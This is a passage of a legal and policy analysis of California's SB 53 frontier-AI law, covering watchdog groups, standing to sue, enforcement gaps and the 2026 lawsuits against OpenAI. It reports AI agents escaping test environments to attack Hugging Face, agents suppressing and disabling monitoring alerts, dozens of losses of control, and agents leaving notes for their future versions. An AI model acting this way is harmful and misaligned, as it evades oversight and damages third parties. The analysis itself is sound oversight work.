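SB 53 requires companies to justify such revisions but not to list what changed, and Zhu thinks it should require both. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of changes to its voluntary policy, so such a list is possible. For the framework it wrote for SB 53, its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its website, so a watchdog that had not saved the February text could not check Anthropic's conduct that month against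 it.

The Midas Project also runs the AI Policy Watchtower, a tracker that logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It would help an investigator establish which promise was in force on a given day.

### Small staffs and interested funders

Few people do this work. Encode, for example, had three full-time employees in 2025. A group of that size cannot read every system card closely, so it will tend to focus on famous companies and dramatic clauses. Breaches of duller commitments, such as rules about who must approve a security exception, may go unnoticed.

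Watchdogs also depend on the companies they criticise for evidence. The Midas Project built much of its case on OpenAI's admissions, and its allegation would have been weaker if the system card had said less about the limits of the company's tests and monitoring. Companies could learn from this to disclose less and promise less. The Future of Life Institute says that xAI has no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models. xAI gets a poor grade for this, but watchdogs also have fewer commitments to check it against.

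The institute has strong views of its own, and in 2023 it campaigned for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its largest gift, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum who has written about the dangers of AI. Elon Musk, who founded xAI and has sued OpenAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. xAI received an F, so it doesn't seem to have been treated favourably because of his gift.

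Sneha Revanur, one of the index's seven reviewers, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. If six reviewers gave a company 2.3, a C+, and the seventh gave it zero, the average would fall to 1.97, a C-. Nothing suggests that any reviewer did this, but outsiders can't rule it out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Bias matters less when a watchdog quotes the clause it says a developer broke and gives its evidence. Anyone can read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and judge whether the Midas Project has interpreted it fairly, regardless of who funds the group. Grades require more trust, although trackers with different funders and methods can expose each other's mistakes, as Ayres and Braithwaite hoped rival groups would.

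### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin wrote on X that October that the subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed other critics, including the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

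OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Musk, who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit business. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He said this raised fair questions about who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

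Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Encode's funding, because Encode had chosen to take part in the case. It is less convincing for the Midas Project, which had taken no part in it. It is also unclear why OpenAI needed messages about a safety bill to find out whether Musk was paying its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

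A subpoenaed group has to find a lawyer and search its records even if it has nothing to hide, which is a much heavier burden for three people than for OpenAI. The following February, Encode and the Midas Project both still accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments, but the subpoenas may have deterred smaller groups from starting similar work.

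## What outside groups may see, negotiate and sue over

After accusing OpenAI of breaking its own framework, the Midas Project could only wait to see whether the Attorney General would act. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted such groups to have the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with firms and have the same right to sue as the regulator. California gives them some of the information but no part in negotiations. They cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, though some may be able to sue under another state law.

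### What they can read

| Material | What outside groups get | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports | The published version | The published version |
| Passages that a developer redacts | A description of the redaction and the reason for it, where the developer can safely give them | The same, unless the Attorney General obtains the original in an investigation |
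| Incident reports | Anonymised annual information from 2027 | OES gets the full report and may share it |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | OES gets the summary |
| Covered employees' reports to the Attorney General | Anonymised annual information from 2027 | The Attorney General gets the full report |

The missing information can decide a case. A summary of risk from internal use might have shown the Midas Project how widely OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, but the group had no right to read one.

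Ayres and Braithwaite would give every member of the group access to the regulator's files. Sharing some of these documents that widely would be reckless. If a report explains how agents got past a company's safeguards, sending it to thousands of members would be close to publishing it. California could instead let a few experts from approved groups read the files in confidence. Ordinary members could not check whether their own experts had become too lenient, but the experts could at least tell whether officials had ignored a serious report.

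Outside groups could also lose access to some of the information companies now publish. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, on the grounds that it violates the company's right to free speech. Legal experts worry that an appeals court ruling could undermine other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. If courts struck down SB 53's publication requirements for the same reason, watchdogs would have far less published information to compare with a company's conduct.

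### A bargain without the groups

SB 53 gives outside groups no part in the state's dealings with developers. When OES worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, it did not have to invite anyone else.

The agreement on OpenAI's restructuring shows that the state and a developer can settle safety terms without any outside group being a party. The agreement rests on charity law, not SB 53, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and the Attorney General oversees charitable assets in California. In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta reached the agreement with OpenAI, which allowed its business to become a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt the release of a model, and that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety. These terms overlap with what a frontier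 AI framework covers.

EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, had campaigned over the restructuring. It says it helped push Bonta to investigate and OpenAI to drop its original plan to end nonprofit control. If that is right, a group can influence an agreement without taking part in the negotiations. But the coalition disliked the final terms, and in May 2026 it wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit them.

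Its letter drew on evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they stood to gain personally, and that nobody had fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets. It also cited messages between Sam Altman and two Microsoft executives as a reason to doubt that OpenAI's board was independent of Microsoft. It made two requests:

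- an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public;
- a review of whether the nonprofit's governance, and its record of keeping to the agreement, protect those assets against conflicts of interest.

These are a campaign's allegations, and Bonta may have had good answers to them. But a valuation is most useful before a deal. The coalition puts the nonprofit's assets at $180 billion or more, so a 1% error would amount to at least $1.8 billion. A group in the negotiations could have asked for the valuation before Bonta agreed to the terms. Instead, the coalition had to wait until a rival's lawsuit revealed new evidence, then hope that Bonta would reconsider his decision.

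Under charity law, the coalition could also sue over a charity's assets if the Attorney General authorised it. But it would be seeking permission from the official whose deal it was criticising.

There are good reasons to negotiate in private. Voters elect the Attorney General but not the coalition. Companies may be more candid in a small meeting, and talks with 50 organisations could go on for years. Admitting one group to the talks, bound to keep trade secrets confidential, would avoid most of these problems.

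### Who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law

A group that wants to bring its own lawsuit must use a law other than SB 53. The most likely choice is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf without having been harmed. One law firm became notorious for suing car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations and pressing them to settle. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can still sue without such a loss.

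Three kinds of private plaintiff might meet this test after a developer breaks its promises. One is a customer who paid for a chatbot because she believed a false claim about its safety. In Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." because they said they would not have bought the locks otherwise. The chatbot customer could make a similar argument, but she would have to show that the claim influenced her.

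A victim of an attack has a simpler case. Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating the July break-in and repairing its systems, but it would still have to connect that loss to an unlawful or unfair practice by OpenAI.

An advocacy group usually buys nothing from the developer and suffers no attack, so it has to rely on the cost of its own work to show a loss. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours helping doctors deal with an insurer's policy. The state's Supreme Court held that diverting staff time could count as lost money or property if the group was pursuing a genuine mission it already had and the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit.

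A group that teaches schools to use AI safely would have a plausible claim if it learned that a developer had skipped a test and took two employees off other projects for a month to warn schools. A watchdog that spent the same month reading system cards would have a weaker claim, because that is its ordinary work, and a court may see a letter it sends to the Attorney General as preparation for litigation.

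Private plaintiffs who win can get an injunction and recover money the company took from them. They cannot collect damages or civil penalties, so Hugging Face could not use this law to make OpenAI pay for the repairs.

### Whether that law can enforce SB 53

The Unfair Competition Law treats a business practice as unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, even one that gives private people no right to sue. In Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although the ban was a criminal law that prosecutors enforce. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), the court let customers sue over breaches of a federal banking law after Congress repealed their right to sue directly under that law.

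The same court has been stricter in insurance cases. The state's Insurance Commissioner enforces rules on how insurers handle claims. Under Zhang v. Superior Court (2013), a customer cannot sue under the Unfair Competition Law solely because an insurer broke those rules, but she can sue if the insurer's conduct also breaks another law. A developer would compare SB 53 to the insurance rules because the legislature named one official to enforce SB 53.

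The text of SB 53 better supports the view that an outside group can sue for an injunction. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, but the law doesn't mention suits for an injunction, and it preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A court could still decide that the legislature meant the Attorney General alone to choose which breaches to take to court. If a group were allowed to sue, it could ask a judge to order a developer to publish a missing report or run a promised test.

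### The suit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop the five developers from building more powerful systems. The best known of the nonprofits is Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, who is Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an incorruptible campaigner. The others are the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable Education Fund.

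The case rests on the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
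- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, which means interfering with the public's health or its use of property. In this case the property includes computer systems.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the attack on Hugging Face and lists other incidents, including access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their products, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors, in the filing for its planned share sale, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a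 catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs took this opening evidence from news reports, public statements and company documents, not from the confidential reports that developers send to California.

According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the injunction would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced ones on the day of the filing. It would also stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

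Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A day after the filing, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled.

OpenAI had already responded to a similar demand from Florida, whose attorney general asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesperson said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". The nonprofits' suit partly avoids that objection by naming five developers, but every other developer could continue.

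### Obstacles to the suit

The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms the companies' models could cause, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Aetna decision makes this argument plausible. But the medical association in that case was responding to one insurer's policy, while these groups must trace their spending to each of five developers. A group that already campaigned on AI may also struggle to show which work it gave up.

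The plaintiffs must then show that the companies broke the law. None of the five practices on Bot Mutiny's list is a failure to follow a published framework, so the court could decide the whole case without settling whether private groups can enforce SB 53. Showing that agents broke into a stranger's computer would be much easier than showing that building a more capable model is itself unlawful, since SB 53 regulates frontier models without banning them. The plaintiffs can answer that point with another California Supreme Court decision, Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999), which distinguished between failing to prohibit something and permitting it.

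Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control failures substantial but thinks the plaintiffs go too far when they treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Engineers can't predict everything an aircraft will do either, and regulators still let it fly once the risks are low enough. The biggest problem may be the remedy, because proving that AI is dangerous doesn't establish that a court may halt a whole field of research. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports doubts among lawyers about suing before a disaster happens.

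A freeze would also be difficult to supervise. If a company released a model that was better at finding software flaws but worse at chemistry than the one it had on 12 November, the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable", and perhaps make similar decisions every few weeks. California judges sometimes refuse injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law that would make them do a specialist agency's job. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case about nursing home staffing levels on that ground. The argument is weaker for AI because California has no agency that supervises frontier models the way its health officials supervise nursing homes.

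A narrower order would face fewer of these objections. The court could, for instance, require the companies to keep agents off the open internet during hacking tests unless someone is watching them.

### How the Clean Water Act does it

Some American statutes give citizens a clear right to enforce them. Under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, people whose interests a polluter harms can sue it for exceeding its discharge limits. They must first give the polluter, the state and the federal government 60 days' notice. They cannot bring their own case if an agency is already diligently pursuing the breach in court, but they can usually join the agency's case. Any fine goes to the US Treasury, and the court can make the polluter pay a successful group's legal costs.

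Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw (2000) shows why the word "diligently" matters. Laidlaw, a waste company in South Carolina, had repeatedly discharged too much mercury into a river. When environmental groups gave notice that they would sue, Laidlaw's lawyer asked the state agency to sue first, to block them. He drafted the agency's complaint and paid the filing fee. The company and the agency settled for $100,000 just before the notice period ended. A federal judge found that this was not diligent enforcement, let the groups continue, and eventually set a penalty of $405,800. The case is a clear example of the problem Ayres and Braithwaite describe, in which a regulator and a firm settle matters between themselves.

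The same judge found no proof that the mercury violations had harmed the environment. Someone who thinks agencies should save their efforts for serious harm could therefore see the case as a waste of money.

It is harder to tell whether citizen suits add to public enforcement in general. Environmental groups brought many more of them when federal enforcement fell sharply in the early 1980s, which suggests that they were filling a gap. But an official who expects a group to sue may spend her budget elsewhere, and nobody can tell from a count of lawsuits how many cases she would otherwise have brought. The notice period is meant to limit this overlap. In Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation (1987), the US Supreme Court said that citizen suits are meant to "supplement rather than to supplant" government action.

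The court also held in Gwaltney that citizens cannot sue over breaches that are wholly in the past. It reasoned that if they could, an agency might waive a fine in return for expensive new pollution equipment, and a citizen could then sue for the fine anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that an aggressive group would ruin a working deal in this way. A similar rule in California would bar a suit over a test that a developer skipped in February and ran in March.

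Water pollution is also easier to prove. Polluters have to measure their discharges and file reports that the public can read, so a group can often find a breach by comparing two numbers. Copying the Clean Water Act's right to sue into SB 53 without its public data would help much less. Suppose the Attorney General and three groups each have a one in ten chance of proving a given breach, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

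1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

But if all four read the same system card and it leaves out the crucial fact, they will all fail. The chance may then stay close to 10%, no matter how many groups can sue.

### The case against private suits

Nuisance suits are the usual objection, and the campaign against repair shops shows that the risk is real. Frontier developers can afford to fight a weak case, so they are less likely to settle just to end it. The exchange of documents before a trial is a greater risk to them, because it could expose trade secrets or reveal their research to a competitor who funds the plaintiff. Judges can restrict who reads such documents. California could also require notice to the Attorney General and send any penalties to the state, which would leave less money for opportunistic lawyers.

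Contradictory orders are a more serious risk. Besides the nonprofits and Florida, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. An antitrust suit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this excessive caution may have harmed subscribers. One court could order a company to slow down while another punished it for agreeing with its rivals to do so. Giving one official control of enforcement would stop Californian groups from adding to this risk, but would not remove it, since other states' laws and federal law would still apply.

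Private suits could also make companies disclose less. The Midas Project's use of OpenAI's own system card already gave developers a reason to admit and promise less, and that reason would be stronger if any group could sue based on such admissions.

California could reduce that danger by letting groups sue only when a developer fails to publish something the law requires, such as a transparency report for a new model. A group could prove such a breach by checking the developer's website, and the developer could not protect itself by publishing less. But this right would not have helped the Midas Project, whose complaint concerned OpenAI's internal conduct.

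## From a report to a sanction

Most outside groups cannot sue a developer, so their evidence has to pass through a state office before it can lead to a penalty. Employees and watchdogs can write to the Attorney General, who can take a developer to court, but developers send their incident reports to OES, which cannot bring a case.

### Who reads each signal

| Signal | Who reads it | Must that office pass it on? | What more can it demand? | What can it order? |
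|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's tip | Attorney General | Only calls to his hotline, which he must refer to the appropriate authority | Documents and testimony | Nothing without a judge |
| Incident report | OES | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Watchdog's complaint | Attorney General | No | Documents and testimony | Nothing without a judge |

If an employee calls the hotline about a breach of SB 53, the appropriate authority is the Attorney General himself. The appropriate authority is less clear if the employee reports a catastrophic danger that involves no breach of law. The Institute for Law & AI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General may share the report with OES, the Governor or the legislature, but OES could not make the company act on it.

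SB 53 sets no deadline for the state to examine a tip, and it doesn't require officials to tell the employee what they did with it. A company must update her every month if she uses its anonymous channel, so she may hear less from the state than she would have from her employer. She can sue if the company punishes her for the report, but she can't sue to make it deal with the danger she reported.

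An incident report can reach OES but never get to the Attorney General. Suppose a developer reports that an agent injured a technician, and the description suggests that the company skipped a check promised in its framework. OES staff may focus on the threat and miss the broken promise. The Attorney General could ask to see the report, but he would first have to know that it existed.

A watchdog's complaint goes to the Attorney General, who enforces the law, but he doesn't have to investigate or reply. Ten months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, he had announced no action. He may still be investigating the complaint confidentially, as prosecutors often do, partly to protect companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

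### The power to demand documents

The Attorney General's main investigative tool is the subpoena, a power much older than SB 53. California's Government Code lets him demand documents and question witnesses under oath before he files a lawsuit, and he does not need proof of a breach. In Brovelli v. Superior Court (1961), the California Supreme Court held that investigative subpoenas are valid if the law authorises the inquiry, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. If a company refuses to comply, he has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the company can object that the demand is too broad or covers privileged material.

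A subpoena is a poor substitute for an inspection. If a framework promises that a person will always watch the company's hacking tests, a subpoena would produce the written policy and perhaps a staff rota, but an inspector could arrive unannounced at night and see whether anyone was there.

The state also needs people who can understand what the company hands over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged so many messages that METR's researchers had to rely on AI tools to read them. Hirst and Hossain write in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The Institute for Law & AI thinks that his office and OES both need specialists and should work closely together.

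### The pyramid California has

SB 53 provides for a severe penalty but very few milder enforcement measures. Some older laws partly fill this gap.

| Step, from the top down | Under SB 53 | Under other California law |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a licence | **Missing**: developers don't need a licence | No general licence for AI developers |
| Suspension of a model | **Missing** | A judge might order it |
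| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law |
| Order to fix a problem | **Missing** | A judge can issue an injunction |
| Inspection | **Missing** | The Attorney General can subpoena documents and witnesses |
| Formal warning | **Missing** | The Attorney General can send a letter, which the company may ignore |
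| Advice and persuasion | Officials can talk to developers, though the law sets out no procedure | The same |

California's workplace safety agency has most of the enforcement powers that nobody has over frontier models under SB 53. Its inspectors can enter a factory, issue a citation with a deadline for fixing the problem, and forbid the use of a machine that puts workers in imminent danger.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that a clause in its framework was ambiguous. An official could have issued a formal warning giving the company 30 days either to meet the clause as written or to publish a clearer version with a justification. That would have taken little effort and made OpenAI commit itself in writing. Without such a warning, the Attorney General has to choose between an informal conversation and an investigation that may end in a lawsuit.

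California has tried formal warnings in consumer privacy. Until 2023, its main privacy law required the Attorney General to give companies notice and 30 days to fix a breach before he could sue. Bonta reported in July 2021 that 75% of the companies that received a notice had complied in time. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation. Adding a link to a shop's website is easier than changing how a developer tests models, so we shouldn't expect the same rate for frontier AI. A right to fix every breach also lets a company break each rule once without penalty, which is a bad policy if the first breach could kill people.

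Ayres and Braithwaite warned that an agency whose only sanction is drastic will seldom dare to use it, and that firms will realise this. SB 53 also lacks intermediate sanctions, but its top sanction is small. The case for this design is that the legislature wanted a light-touch law, and that officials with little experience of AI might do a lot of damage by switching off a model on which thousands of businesses depend. That is a good argument against giving OES an unrestricted power of suspension, but it doesn't explain why nobody can issue a written warning.

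### What a concealed breach would cost

A developer that hides a breach pays SB 53's penalty only if several things go wrong for it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the Attorney General learns of the breach, a 50% chance that he then sues, and a 50% chance that he wins:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

The company then faces a 10% chance of a penalty. The next table gives the expected cost of one violation at several overall probabilities of a penalty, assuming the maximum fine of $1 million. It also shows how long two companies would take to bring in that much revenue, one with $500 million a year (about the least a large developer can have) and one with $20 billion.

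| Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Time to earn it at $500 million a year | Time to earn it at $20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | 53 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 10% | $100,000 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 25% | $250,000 | 4 hours 23 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 50% | $500,000 | 8 hours 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 17 hours 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

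Even if punishment were certain, the penalty would be less than the smaller company's revenue for one day. The penalties could be much higher if a court counted each day of a breach separately, which SB 53 doesn't rule out. A 90-day breach would then carry a maximum penalty of $90 million. At a 10% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $9 million, or 1.8% of the smaller company's annual revenue and 0.045% of the larger one's.

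### How the investigation of OpenAI began

Other states acted before California. On 3 August 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. Brenna Bird of Iowa led the group, which included the attorneys general of Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas. All fifteen were Republicans, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, did not sign.

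In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the attorneys general argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including any complaints about its safeguards and any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves. Destroying such evidence could lead to court sanctions. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation and stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it could run them safely.

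This was close to the formal warning that SB 53 lacks. It described the conduct, set out what had to change and threatened further action. But the attorneys general could not make OpenAI stop the tests without going to court.

On 24 August, one of them, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the attack.

Bonta announced his own investigation in early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The agreement he signed over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 already required security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. That agreement gave him a reason to ask questions unrelated to SB 53's definitions.

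California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, more than five weeks after Alabama's. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said that the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta warned that developers could face legal liability if they failed to ensure that their models would not carry out or assist cyberattacks, according to *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's account of a Reuters story.

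### The complaint of 16 November

Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had filed their own suit there four days earlier.

The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for experiments, and told the public that it kept those experiments under strict control. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped their test environment. The state therefore rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the complaint.

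Some of these allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled people about its safeguards. But an internal policy may not be part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding, and a promise to keep tests isolated may not concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The state can avoid both problems under the Unfair Competition Law by showing that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public. It could also use a proven breach of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

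Another allegation is more relevant to incident reporting. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during ordinary work, OpenAI might have had to report it to OES as deception. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed such a report, because incident reports are confidential.

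### Eighty losses of control and a dispute over documents

Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents at most.

The 80 incidents may vary a great deal. One agent might have read a web page it wasn't supposed to see, while another might have taken over part of a company's network. The total alone therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI hid 53 serious attacks, but it does suggest that an official inquiry obtained information that had not become public through OpenAI's voluntary disclosures or under OES's reading of SB 53.

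According to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta says he should have received much more. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Members of Congress were also unsuccessful when they asked OpenAI for key records, according to Mission Local.

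OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour. He cited its technical report, the independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He also objected that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

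OpenAI may have published an unusually detailed report and still given investigators little else. A court could settle much of this dispute by comparing the subpoena with what the company handed over. The complaint that Bonta singled out OpenAI has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems. But a prosecutor can start with the company that had the largest known incident, and an order against OpenAI would give its competitors a good idea of what the state expects.

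The lawsuit may also help Bonta get the documents. In civil litigation, each side can demand relevant records and question the other's witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Litigation is an expensive way to get information that an inspector could have asked to see.

### What the state could win

The complaint asks for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A court would have to find 400 violations to reach the maximum that SB 53 allows for one. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

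80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

But courts can count violations in other ways. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, but there were about 240,000 violations because each misleading communication could count as one. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. The state would have to prove that the statements were misleading, and OpenAI would argue that few customers had seen them.

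Bonta also wants restitution and any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged violations. The profits could be hard to calculate because the agents involved in the attack were running in tests rather than serving customers.

An injunction may matter more than financial penalties. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and have people monitor them. That might change common practice. Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies control the models they test mainly through other AI systems or written instructions to the models. If OpenAI deliberately disobeyed an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, it could owe up to $6,000 a day on top of any punishment for contempt of court.

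The nuisance claim is less certain. The state must show substantial and unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, but the victim in July was one company. Bonta answers that similar attacks could reach any computer connected to the internet. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

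California courts have ruled both ways on nuisance claims against companies. One judge found that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. In 2021 another judge rejected a nuisance claim against four opioid manufacturers. OpenAI will probably argue that it has already closed the gaps its agents used, so no nuisance remains for a judge to end. That argument would be harder to make if the state can prove the more than 80 incidents.

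### Whether California bypassed SB 53

In 2026, the state went from following events to opening an investigation, issuing a subpoena and filing a lawsuit within about four months of the attack. But Bonta began the investigation after the attack had become public (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint's introduction does not attribute any of its evidence to an SB 53 incident report or a covered employee's tip.

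There is a case that California bypassed SB 53. OES had said that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, and Bonta then sued under laws that existed long before frontier AI. Alabama is even stronger evidence, because it responded to the same attack in much the same way without SB 53 to rely on, and it sent its subpoena before California did.

Others could reply that general law is supposed to provide the stronger sanctions. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, and the Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek an injunction, a remedy SB 53 doesn't mention. A transparency law can still help such a case by making companies put their promises in writing, so that a prosecutor can compare those promises with what happened. On this view, Bonta had no reason to argue about whether 50 people might have died when he could ask whether OpenAI had told the truth about its tests.

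That defence explains his choice of law well, but not how the state would have learned of the attack if Hugging Face had stayed quiet, or what it would have done about a smaller breach. The February allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a written promise of the kind that SB 53 makes binding, but had led to no public enforcement by early December. In the July case, the victim called the police, the press covered the attack worldwide, and fifteen other attorneys general asked questions. General law gave California a strong upper step in enforcement, but the state reached it because of the publicity, without visibly using the lower steps.

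Outside information helped once the investigation had begun. The complaint says that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, which matches the figure METR published in August. It also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Outsiders and insiders can therefore strengthen a case without using the channels that SB 53 created, though Bonta did not learn of the attack from either source.

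### Federal action and preemption

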